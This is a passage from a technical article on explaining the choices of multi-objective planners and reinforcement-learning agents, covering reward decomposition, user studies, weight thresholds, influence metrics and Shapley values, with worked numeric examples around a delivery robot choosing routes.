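The components also exposed a programming problem. Some of HRA's values for penalties were large and positive, which is impossible for a reward type that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could produce small positive values, which were then used in the targets for later updates and grew. The total value can be positive or negative, so it probably would not have revealed the mistake on its own.

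### Reading the values of the chosen action

Correct component values can still mislead people who look only at the chosen action. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, used drQ's rule to train a robot arm to pick up objects of a given shape in a given order of colours. The robot chooses a point in a camera image and tries to grasp whatever is there. These are the values for three points in one of their examples:

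| Point | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen point, on a blue cube | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Alternative A, on a blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Alternative B, on a red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

Their simplest explanation names the component with the highest value for the chosen action, which here is colour. Colour explains why the robot preferred this point to B, but not why it preferred it to A, which has a slightly better colour value and was rejected because of its shape value. Explaining the choice by colour alone is the same error as explaining the choice of route P by its large time cost. Lu and colleagues also give an explanation that compares actions, which avoids this error.

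### Continuous actions

drQ has to find the best action in each state, which is easy with a short list but difficult for a robot that can set each motor to any speed. Actor-critic methods solve this problem with two kinds of network: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic a separate output for each reward type. Every output uses the next action chosen by the same actor, and the program adds up the outputs before using them to improve the actor. The components therefore all describe one policy.

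This method has been applied to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The bonus has to be a separate component, so a complete explanation includes a term that isn't part of the task's reward.

SAC also has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because learned values tend to be too high. If one critic predicts 5 and 2 for two components and the other predicts 3 and 5, the totals are 7 and 8. Taking the lower value for each component would give 3 and 2, a total of 5, which neither critic predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues found that taking all the components from the critic with the lower total works better.

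Learning several values at once can also make training harder, because improving one estimate may worsen another. A simple version of the method performed significantly worse than SAC across eight simulated control tasks. With the change to the critics and a technique for handling conflicting updates, the method slightly outperformed SAC overall, though its results varied more.

Designers can check component values against the rewards the agent later receives. In Lunar Lander, the predictions for the landing reward were wrong at the end of the flight. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simulator waits many steps after touchdown to give this reward. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so it couldn't tell how soon the reward would come. Its predictions improved when the researchers added a measure of how long the spacecraft had been still.

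Component values are less useful for predicting the effect of new weights. If the program stores them without their weights, it can quickly calculate what the current policy would be worth under any weighting. But as MacGlashan and colleagues warn, this doesn't show what would happen if the agent learned a new policy for those weights. For example, tripling the weight on time makes Q the best route, as the first section showed, so the robot should now turn left. But turning right still looks better, with a total cost of 32, because the old component values are based on the robot continuing along R. The drQ values for turning left become 36, 0 and 3, a total of 39.

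Recent work often splits values by reward type to improve learning rather than to explain actions. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) estimates a value for each reward type and uses these values to detect when two types would change the policy in conflicting ways. It then removes the conflicting part of the lower-priority change. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) follows HRA in giving a robot's critic separate outputs for the overall task and for grasping, which helps it learn from noisy observations. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) adds up separate values for a sequence of goals, and cites Juozapaitis and colleagues as showing that such a sum remains valid when the agent learns from another policy's actions.

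Anyone who reuses component values as explanations needs to check which next action the training targets assume, because an agent can perform well even if these values don't match what it will do.

### Splitting by time

A component value also hides when the rewards will arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down is worth 3.52. The expected rewards at each step show why:

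| Direction | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both directions earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. Splitting the value into coins and treasure would not show this.

The method of Towers and colleagues predicts the reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all the reward after that. By the linearity of expectation, these predictions add up to the total value. The network has to learn each one separately, because many lists of rewards have the same sum. When the researchers trained it only to get the sum right, the individual predictions did not converge to the correct values.

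They retrained existing agents for three Atari video games to make these predictions. The new agents scored at least as well as the originals (for example, 399 against 387 in Breakout), but training ran about 10% slower. The predictions explain the retrained agents, not the originals.

In another game, Seaquest, the researchers compared firing immediately with waiting. Firing brought a reward sooner, and waiting brought a similar reward slightly later. The predictions were the same after that, so the choice affected when the agent would score but made no long-term difference.

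Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the value by time and reward type together:

$$V^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(s_h,a_h) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

Their program learns the expected total for the next step, the next two steps, and so on, then subtracts each total from the one after it to find what each step contributes. This lets it learn from data collected under a different policy, which matters because a comparison also requires predictions for actions the agent wouldn't normally take. They prove that the totals converge to the correct values, but again only when the values are stored in a table.

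The method was tested on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger without running out of fuel. Each attempt to move uses 1 unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi goes straight to the passenger and will probably finish the trip after 9 or 10 steps, with some risk of running out. With 9 units, it refuels first and reaches the passenger at about step 18. The predictions show the fuel level at which the strategy changes. They could also help a designer decide whether to raise the penalty for running out so that the taxi refuels even with 10 units.

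In another state, the program compares going south, which the taxi chose, with going east. Both carry a similar risk of running out of fuel. South is better mainly because the eastern trip is longer and includes a stop to refuel.

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable because the mean squared errors for the predicted probabilities were all below 0.001. But the largest errors, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and from about 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it didn't choose, depending on the event. Explaining why the taxi didn't go east relies on predictions for an action it didn't choose, so such an explanation could occasionally be badly wrong.

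*TalkToAgent* (2025) also offers both kinds of split. It uses a language model to identify the components in an agent's reward code and rewrite the code to return each one separately. This is convenient when nobody has already separated the terms. But the new components must add up to the original reward in every state, or the explanation will describe a different objective.

### User studies of reward bars

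Reward decomposition is the most common way to explain an agent's action by its expected rewards. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) found it in 8 of the 10 papers that gave such explanations. Only 55 of the survey's 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bar charts of component values on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas of a map. The agent had six reward types, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. One group saw the reward bars, another saw saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values),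 a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing the agent's choice and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Taken together, the two groups that saw bars scored significantly higher than the two that didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

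The bars especially helped people understand the agent's general aims. Of the 46 people who mentioned that it was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Eight people noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent expected these penalties because it learned by a form of drSARSA, and its values still included the random attacks it had sometimes made on friendly forts while exploring. After training, it never seemed to attack them unless it had no alternative, so the penalties in the bars were a false forecast of its behaviour, even though they correctly reflected what it had learned.

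The bars didn't reliably help people predict individual decisions, and accuracy did not improve over the session in any group. In one case, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because the decision depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps showed more clearly. In three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. Some people in the group with both explanations said they had too much information. The group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

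*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) asked people to identify agents' priorities instead of predicting their actions. One study had 127 participants and used a highway driving simulator, and the other had 159 participants and used the video game Ms. Pacman. Participants saw either typical moments or moments when the agent's choice mattered most. Half of the groups watched short videos, and the others saw still images with reward bars. Participants then had to say, for example, whether an agent cared more about speed or about staying in the right-hand lane.

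The bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were fairly close. These were the success rates for that agent:

| Moments shown | Videos | Images with bars |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 18% | 44% |
| Most important | 26% | 55% |

The bars were less useful for a Ms. Pacman agent that valued eating ghosts only slightly more than ordinary dots. They raised accuracy from 12% to 20% with typical moments, but only from 30% to 31% with the most important ones. Overall, people who saw the bars were more accurate than those who watched the videos of important moments, but no more confident or satisfied.

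Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well, because the bars show almost exactly what participants had to identify. They also say that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making. The agents did choose actions by adding up the values in the bars, but because they were trained with HRA, each value estimated the future reward of one type if the agent pursued only that type, which it might never do. In the Ms. Pacman study, the researchers used these values, along with the agents' behaviour, to decide which answers were correct. Participants could therefore score well by reading the bars accurately, even where the bars were a poor guide to the rewards the agent would collect.

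## Removing or reweighting a term and planning again

Term-by-term differences and component values describe plans made under one fixed objective. To learn whether the planner would have chosen a different plan under another objective, an engineer has to change the objective, run the planner again and compare the two plans.

### The leave-one-out test

The simplest change is to delete a term. For a chosen plan $p$, the leave-one-out test of term $i$ has three steps:

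1. Remove term $i$ from the objective, but keep the other terms, their weights and the constraints.
2. Run the planner again to find the plan $q$ with the smallest $\sum_{j \neq i} w_j\, c_j(q)$.
3. Compare the new plan with $p$. If they differ, the original choice depended on term $i$.

For the delivery robot, the test gives these totals:

| Deleted term | P | Q | R | Plan | Margin over closest rival |
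|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 15 | P | 3 |
| Time | 2 | 16 | 3 | P | 1 |
| Collision | 11 | 12 | 15 | P | 1 |
| Intrusion | 11 | 12 | 12 | P | 1 |

The robot still takes P if the engineer deletes any one term, so the choice doesn't depend on any single term. Collision and intrusion still matter, because deleting both sends the robot along Q (the next section deals with such cases).

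The term-by-term differences explain these results. Deleting term $i$ subtracts its difference $\Delta_i$ from the margin, so an alternative can overtake P only if $\Delta_i$ is larger than the margin. The largest difference is 7 against Q, where the margin is 8, and 2 against R, where the margin is 3. If every plan is listed, subtraction is enough to test a deletion. But most planners don't list every plan, and an unlisted one might win under the new objective, so the planner has to search again.

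*Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) reports that its vehicle planner produces oscillating trajectories without a penalty on steering effort, which shows what the penalty prevents. It also reports that removing the path-length term produces trajectories that are suboptimal under the full objective. This result is less informative, since removing any term that affects the plan can have the same effect.

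Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, tested the effect of deleting a term over whole drives. Their planner adjusts the trajectories proposed by a learned driving model, and one of its eight terms rewards progress along the route. When they deleted this term, completed routes fell from 22 to 15 out of 36, mean speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 metres per second, and collisions fell from 10 to 2. The drop in collisions doesn't show that the progress term had caused most of them, because, as Hu and colleagues warn, a stalled car may never reach the place where a collision could happen. An early change in a drive also leads to different situations later, so this kind of test measures a term's effect on driving in general and doesn't explain any single choice.

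### Weight thresholds

Someone who thinks the robot is too slow may want to know how much more time would have to count before it took another route. The answer is a weight threshold, the multiplier on one term at which the plan changes. If the margin over an alternative is $M$, multiplying the weight of term $i$ by $m$ changes it to

$$M + (m-1)\,\Delta_i$$

This reaches zero at $m = 1 - M/\Delta_i$. For the three routes, the totals are:

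| Term multiplied by $m$ | P | Q | R | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | $10m + 2$ | $4m + 16$ | $12m + 3$ | To Q above $7/3$ |
| Collision | $m + 11$ | $8m + 12$ | $15$ | To R above $4$ |
| Intrusion | $m + 11$ | $8m + 12$ | $3m + 12$ | None |

Multiplying the intrusion term by any non-negative number leaves P as the chosen plan, because P has the lowest value for that term and also the lowest total for the other two.

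Removing or reweighting a term can make the planner switch to a plan other than the second-best one. R is only 3 units behind P, while Q is 8 behind, but raising the weight on time makes the planner switch to Q because R is even slower than P.

Unlike raw weights, these multipliers don't depend on the units of measurement. They also stay the same if the designers add the same loading time to every route. But each threshold holds only while the other weights stay fixed. The robot still takes P if either the weight on time doubles or the weight on collision halves, but if both happen, P's total is 21.5 and Q's is 20, so the robot takes Q.

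When there are too many plans to list, an engineer can find the thresholds by planning repeatedly. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems*, describe a widely used procedure called the Eisner-Severance method:

1. Find the best plans at the lowest and highest multipliers of interest.
2. Calculate the multiplier at which these two plans have the same total, and run the planner there.
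3. If no plan has a lower total, this multiplier is a threshold. Otherwise, repeat step 2 with the new plan and each of the original two.

Suppose route S from the earlier example is available, with costs of 9, 3 and 1, and the multiplier on time can be anything from 0 to 5. The planner returns P at 0 and Q at 5. P and Q tie at a multiplier of 7/3, where each has a total cost of about 25.3, but S costs only 25. P and S tie at 2, S and Q tie at 2.4, and no other route is cheaper at either point. The robot therefore takes P below 2, S between 2 and 2.4, and Q above 2.4. Comparing only P and Q would put the first change at 7/3, which is too high.

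The search took five planning runs. In general, finding all the thresholds for one weight takes between $2B-1$ and $3B-2$ runs, where $B$ is the number of different plans the planner returns as the weight varies. Nemesch and colleagues report that for shortest-path problems, $B$ can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. But an explanation often needs only the threshold nearest the current weight, so the search can skip the more distant ones.

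### The smallest change that produces a given plan

A user may want a particular route and not mind which weights change to get it. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest change to a problem's parameters that makes a wanted solution optimal. A weak counterfactual explanation only requires the wanted solution to tie for best, while a strong one requires every optimal solution to be a wanted one. Multiplying the weight on time by exactly 7/3 gives a weak explanation for Q, and any slightly larger multiplier gives a strong one.

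Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, also define a relative version, in which the wanted solution's total only has to be no more than a fixed multiple of the original optimum. For example, reducing the collision weight to 3/8 of its value lowers Q's total to 15, which is 1.25 times P's original total. The robot would still take P, so this kind of explanation doesn't show what would change the choice.

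How one measures the size of a change also affects which change is smallest, and so whether the explanation involves time. If size is the straight-line distance between the old and new multipliers, the smallest change that makes Q tie with P raises the weight on time by 36% and lowers the other two by 42% each. If the sizes of the three changes are added up instead, the smallest change leaves time alone and lowers the other two by 57% each.

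Changing only the objective is one of the easier versions of this problem. Engelhardt and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, even deciding whether an explanation exists is harder than ordinary integer optimisation when the constraints can change too. Their method took up to a few hours to find the smallest change for problems with at most 40 items.

### Plans that no weights select

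Sometimes no change of weights can produce the wanted plan. Take two terms and three plans with unweighted costs of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). If the weights are $a$ and $b$, the totals are $10b$, $10a$ and $6a + 6b$. For the third plan to win, its total must be no larger than either of the others:

$$6a + 6b \le 10b \quad \text{and} \quad 6a + 6b \le 10a$$

Adding these gives $12a + 12b \le 10a + 10b$, which is impossible unless both weights are zero. But (6, 6) is still Pareto-optimal, because neither of the other plans is better on both terms.

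The third plan would lose under any weights, so it is false to say that it "lost because of the weights". It loses because the planner adds the costs together. The costs of the other two plans average (5, 5), and under any weighting at least one of those plans costs no more than that average. A compromise with costs of (4, 4) would win under equal weights.

This can make a comparison between two plans misleading. Suppose the weights are 1 and 1.1, so the planner chooses (10, 0). The method of Sukkerd and colleagues limits the first cost, so it can find (6, 6) as an alternative even though no weighted sum would select it. It would be correct to explain that saving 4 units on the first term isn't worth 6.6 more on the second. But a user might then expect the planner to choose (6, 6) if the first term counted for more, when in fact the planner switches to (0, 10) once that term's weight exceeds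 1.1.

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, show that this happens in simple robot problems. In one, a robot needs a short path past two obstacles that doesn't go too close to them. A weighted sum misses many of the compromises, however finely the designer adjusts the weights, because there is more than one way round the obstacles. A path halfway between two safe paths may run into an obstacle, so averaging the paths doesn't average their costs. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an indoor robot can't find a path between the obstacles under any weighted sum.

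Wilde and colleagues propose using the largest weighted cost instead of the sum, with a small extra term to break ties. With equal weights, the three plans above then cost 10, 10 and 6, so the compromise wins. With suitable weights, this method can select any Pareto-optimal plan. The researchers tried 200 random sets of weights on each of four problems and counted the distinct trade-offs:

| Problem | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
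|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Driving near another car | 22 | 29 |
| Path network, summed closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
| Path network, minimum closeness to obstacles | 6 | 10 |

Plans are now harder to explain because a plan's cost comes almost entirely from its largest weighted term, and the differences on the separate terms no longer add up to the margin.

### Weight sensitivity in driving planners

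Besides deleting the progress term, Hu and colleagues tested how much their planner's choices depend on its weights. They multiplied six weights, one at a time, by 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, and recorded how often the planner still selected the same trajectory. The test covered 41,858 planning problems in which at least two distinct trajectories kept a safe predicted distance from other road users.

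Changing the weight on progress had the most effect. Halving it left the choice unchanged in 69% of cases. The term that keeps the car close to the path proposed by the learned model had the next largest effect, and halving its weight left the choice unchanged in 79% of cases. For each of the other four weights, the choice stayed the same in more than 90% of cases throughout the range.

The planner's choices were most sensitive to the progress term, which was also the largest weighted term in 94% of the planning problems where the car was moving. But halving its weight changed only 31% of choices, so its effect was smaller than its size suggests.

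The results apply only to the multipliers tested. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 would have missed both of the delivery robot's thresholds, 7/3 and 4. This planner also often chooses a different plan when only the solver's running time changes, as a later section discusses.

In *Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Said, Talj and colleagues (2022) varied all of a planner's weights at once. The planner scores trajectories on smoothness, distance from the lane centre, similarity to the previous choice, distance to obstacles ahead, and lateral safety, which favours the middle of the free space. They tried 50 random sets of weights in several simulated drives.

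All 50 sets of weights completed two simple overtaking tasks, and 46 completed a longer drive with several manoeuvres. The other four failed at a narrow gap, and all had a weight below 10% on lateral safety and above 30% on the lane centre. This makes sense because the lane-centre term pulls the car towards the middle of the lane, while the lateral-safety term pulls it towards the middle of the gap. The test doesn't show whether correcting only one of the two weights would have prevented the failures. With narrower weight ranges, all 50 sets completed the longer drive.

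Said and colleagues conclude that the planner is robust to changes in its weights. But they chose even the wider ranges partly from preliminary simulations, and they say the planner doesn't produce reasonable trajectories outside those ranges.

### The influence metric

For an agent that learns its policy, planning again means training again, which can be slow and expensive. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define an influence metric with an ideal version and a practical one. The ideal version is a leave-one-out test with retraining. For state $s$, it measures the distance between the actions chosen by the best policy with term $i$ and the best policy without it:

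$$I_i^*(s) = \left\lVert \pi^*(s) - \pi^*_{\neg i}(s) \right\rVert$$

The practical version doesn't retrain the agent. It uses the component values of the current policy and compares how a small improvement step would change the current action $a$ with and without the term:

$$I_i(s) = \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_a V(s,a) - \nabla_a V_{\neg i}(s,a) \right\rVert$$

Here $V$ is the total value, $V_{\neg i}$ is the total without term $i$, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_a$ shows which change to the action would raise the value fastest, and how fast. The other terms cancel in the subtraction, so the metric measures how steeply term $i$'s weighted value changes with the action. A term that adds the same large value whatever the agent does has no influence. To compare terms, the researchers usually divide each term's result by the sum of all the results.

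In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent may rely on them too much. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found by comparing component values. The crash penalty had a strong influence early in training but less later, and several other terms never had much.

The researchers also studied a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. In one run, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it could no longer move forward. Early in training, the penalty had more influence, and the robot often stood still. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it towards 1. Over ten trials, the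 robots made significantly more progress early in training than robots trained with a constant weight. This supports the diagnosis, because reweighting the term that the metric had shown to be more influential changed the behaviour as expected.

The practical metric doesn't always match the ideal one. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $a$, and its two terms have values of $-a^2$ and $-3(a-4)^2$. The best speed is 3, where the slopes are −6 and +6, so the practical metric gives each term half of the influence. But deleting the first term would move the best speed by 1, to 4, and deleting the second would move it by 3, to 0, so the second term has three times as much influence by the ideal metric. With only two smooth terms, the slopes always cancel at the best action, unless that action is at the edge of the permitted range.

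### Fitting a simple model to nearby problems

Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, change many parameters at once and summarise the results. Their method, CLEMO, works as follows:

1. Create many problems similar to the original by making random changes to its data, such as travel costs or customer demands.
2. Solve each one with the program to be explained, which can be an approximate solver.
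3. Fit simple models that predict the best objective value and each decision from the data, giving more importance to problems closer to the original.

The third step resembles LIME, a common method for explaining machine-learning models. But models fitted separately can make inconsistent predictions. In one of the paper's examples, two decisions must satisfy $4x_1 + 4.1x_2 \le 10$, but separate models predict values that make the left side about 11.7. CLEMO therefore adds two penalties when fitting the models, one for predicted objective values that differ from the objective value of the predicted decisions, and one for predicted decisions that violate the constraints.

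Otto and colleagues compared CLEMO with separately fitted models on three kinds of problem, using 1,000 sampled problems for each explanation:

- **Shortest path.** CLEMO reduced the mismatch between the predicted cost and the predicted path from 112.5 to 6.9, and constraint violations from 54.6 to 21.1. Accuracy was almost the same.
- **Knapsack.** The task was to choose from 25 items without exceeding a capacity. Across 40 problems, CLEMO reduced the mismatch by more than half and constraint violations by more than 99%. Prediction errors rose by 10 to 12% according to the paper's results, although its text puts the increase at roughly 20%.
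- **Vehicle routing.** An approximate solver had five seconds to plan deliveries to 16 customers with 4 vehicles. The researchers describe CLEMO's explanation as significantly more coherent, but the mismatch fell by only about 5% and constraint violations by about 3%.

In the routing problem, the explanation showed that the total cost depended mainly on the distances to customers far from the depot. This describes sensitivity to the problem's data, which can include the weights of an objective. If it does, it matters which of the fitted models we interpret.

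Suppose the delivery robot's sampled weights stay close enough to their original values that the planner always chooses P. The best total is then exactly $10m_1 + m_2 + m_3$, where the $m$'s are the multipliers on time, collision and intrusion. The model of the objective value would therefore have coefficients of 10, 1 and 1, which are P's own costs. It would make time look ten times as important as either of the other terms, repeating the mistake of explaining a choice by cost shares. The models of the decisions would correctly show no sensitivity, but they would not reveal the thresholds at 7/3 and 4 unless the samples covered a wider range.

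### The cost in planning runs

These methods differ widely in how many extra planning runs they need:

| Method | Extra planning runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out test | One per term |
| All thresholds for one weight | $2B-1$ to $3B-2$ for $B$ plans |
| CLEMO | 1,000 in the experiments |
| Influence metric, ideal version | One training run per term |
| Influence metric, practical version | None |

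Hu and colleagues' planner takes about 0.1 seconds per control step on average. At that rate, deleting each of its eight terms in turn and planning again would take about 0.8 seconds, which might be fast enough to answer a passenger's question. Solving 1,000 sampled problems would take about 100 seconds, so it is better suited to analysis after a drive.

Mapping every available trade-off also takes a lot of computation. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out that doing this by changing the weights means solving many separate planning problems, and that a weighted sum would still miss some trade-offs. Its method instead keeps all the promising trajectories in a single search.

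Planners that score a fixed list of candidates can avoid most of the computation. If the program stores each candidate's unweighted value for each term, it can test new weights by recomputing the totals. For other planners, this shortcut tests only the plans already found, so it can miss one that would win under the new weights, as S did between P and Q.

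## Why the effects of terms do not add up

If the engineer deletes any one term from the delivery robot's objective, the robot still takes route P, so the leave-one-out test shows no effect for time, collision or intrusion. But if the engineer deletes both collision and intrusion, leaving only time, the totals are 10 for P, 4 for Q and 12 for R, and the robot takes Q instead.

P beats Q by 8 units, and the collision and intrusion terms each favour P by 7. Deleting either term reduces P's margin over Q to 1, so P still beats Q. Deleting both reduces it to −6, so Q beats P. The effects on the margin add up, since each deletion subtracts 7 units, but the effects on the choice don't, because the choice depends only on whether the margin is above zero.

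Collision and intrusion are redundant here, since either alone is enough to keep the robot from choosing Q. If Q takes 1 unit of time instead of 4, both terms are needed. P's margin over Q is then 5, and deleting either one makes the robot switch to Q. Suppose a term scores 1 if deleting it changes the plan and 0 if it doesn't. The scores of the three terms add up to 0 in the original example and 2 in this one, although each example has one choice to explain.

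### The minimum of a sum

Split the objective into two groups of terms with totals $J_A(p)$ and $J_B(p)$. Every plan's cost is the sum of the two, but the lowest cost is not the sum of the two lowest costs:

$$\min_p \left[J_A(p) + J_B(p)\right] \;\ge\; \min_p J_A(p) + \min_p J_B(p)$$

The inequality holds because the best plan overall can't have a lower cost on either group than that group's minimum. The two sides are equal only if a single plan is best for both groups. On the routes, the lowest time cost is 4 (on Q), the lowest collision cost is 0 (on R) and the lowest intrusion cost is 1 (on P). These add up to 5, but the best total is 12. Plans can't be added, so the plans that minimize each term alone (Q for time, R for collision and P for intrusion) don't sum to the overall choice, P.

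A term's cost in the chosen plan therefore partly reflects the other terms. A robot that minimised only time would have a time cost of 4 units, but P has a time cost of 10. The extra 6 units result from avoiding collisions and intrusions, although they are counted under time.

Barron and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, found the same effect in a simulated robot that plans five seconds ahead. The robot should follow a curved path at 10 metres per second, but it slows down because of a wrongly detected obstacle. One second into the plan, where Barron and Zhang wanted it to go faster, the obstacle cost is zero and the largest costs are for missing the target speed and leaving the path. Over the whole plan, the speed cost is about ten times the obstacle cost. An engineer who looked for the largest cost would blame the speed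 term for the slowdown, although that term pushes the robot to go faster. When Barron and Zhang set the obstacle weight to zero, the robot sped up.

To find such causes without planning again, they calculate a consistency score for each term:

$$\text{score}_i = \left\langle a,\; -w_i F\, \nabla c_i \right\rangle$$

Here $a$ is the direction in which someone wants the plan to change, $\nabla c_i$ is the gradient of the term with respect to the robot's controls, and $F$ converts a small change in the controls into a change in the whole plan. A negative score means the term works against the wanted change. The obstacle term had the most negative score, although the robot was still almost four seconds from the obstacle.

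These scores do add up. At an optimum with no active constraints, they sum to zero because the weighted gradients cancel. But they describe small changes around one plan and can't show whether the planner would jump to a different route. Barron and Zhang prove that, for linear systems, raising the weight of a term with a positive score makes some plan in the wanted direction better than the old one under the new weights. They don't prove that the new best plan lies in that direction, although they report that it does in practice.

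### Sharing the credit between terms

Unlike the leave-one-out test, the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, also covers the cases in which other terms are missing. It imagines building the objective by adding terms one at a time, records how much the result changes when each term arrives, and averages over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the score of a set of terms $S$ and there are $n$ terms in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of term $i$ is

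$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the terms in $S$ come before $i$.

Applying this to a choice requires a score for each set of terms. One option is to score a set 1 if the planner picks P using only those terms, and 0 otherwise. With no terms, every route has an objective value of 0 and there is no reason to pick any of them, so the empty set scores 0. Game theorists call a game scored this way a simple game, as defined in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026).

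There are six orders for the three terms. In each order, one term's arrival makes the planner pick P, and P remains the choice after that:

| Order of adding terms | Deciding term, P and Q only | Deciding term, with R |
|---|---|---|
| Time, collision, intrusion | Collision | Collision |
| Time, intrusion, collision | Intrusion | Intrusion |
| Collision, time, intrusion | Collision | Time |
| Collision, intrusion, time | Collision | Intrusion |
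| Intrusion, time, collision | Intrusion | Intrusion |
| Intrusion, collision, time | Intrusion | Intrusion |

With only P and Q available, the shares are 0 for time, 1/2 for collision and 1/2 for intrusion. This describes the redundancy better than the leave-one-out test, which assigns zero to all three terms.

Adding R changes the shares to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, even though the robot never takes R under the full objective. The shares change because collision alone now selects R instead of P. If collision comes first, another term has to switch the planner back to P, and that term gets the credit. Time is one term that can do this, because P is faster than R.

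Intrusion has the largest share, 2/3, yet multiplying its weight by any non-negative number, including zero, leaves the robot on P. Both results are correct. The reweighting result describes the effect of changing intrusion alone. The share describes how often intrusion would be the deciding term if an engineer started with no terms and added them one at a time in a random order. A user who wants a different route needs the reweighting result, because the share would wrongly suggest changing the intrusion weight.

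### The case for Shapley values and the choices behind them

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that satisfies four conditions. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, state them as follows:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the score of the full set.
- **Symmetry:** terms that contribute equally get equal shares.
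- **Dummy player:** a term that never changes the score gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each share is the sum of the corresponding shares.

With only P and Q, the first three conditions determine the answer. Time never changes whether P wins, so it gets 0. Collision and intrusion are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 1 equally. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which explains changes in business statistics, argues that any complete explanation has to distribute the effects that several factors share, and that the Shapley value does this without an arbitrary rule.

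The conditions apply only after someone has chosen the score. In machine learning, Shapley values divide a prediction among a model's inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues found no consensus on how to score a subset of those inputs (*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, 2022). Some methods replace the missing inputs with fixed or random values, which can create cases unlike anything in the model's training data. Others estimate the missing inputs from the remaining ones, which takes a lot of computation and can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use.

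The scores for a planner's terms leave just as much room for choice. These are the Shapley values for the three routes under four reasonable scores:

| Score of a set of terms | Time | Collision | Intrusion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if P wins, with the empty set scored 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 if P wins, with ties going to P | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| P's margin over its closest rival | −7/6 | 4/3 | 17/6 | 3 |
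| P's margin over Q | −6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

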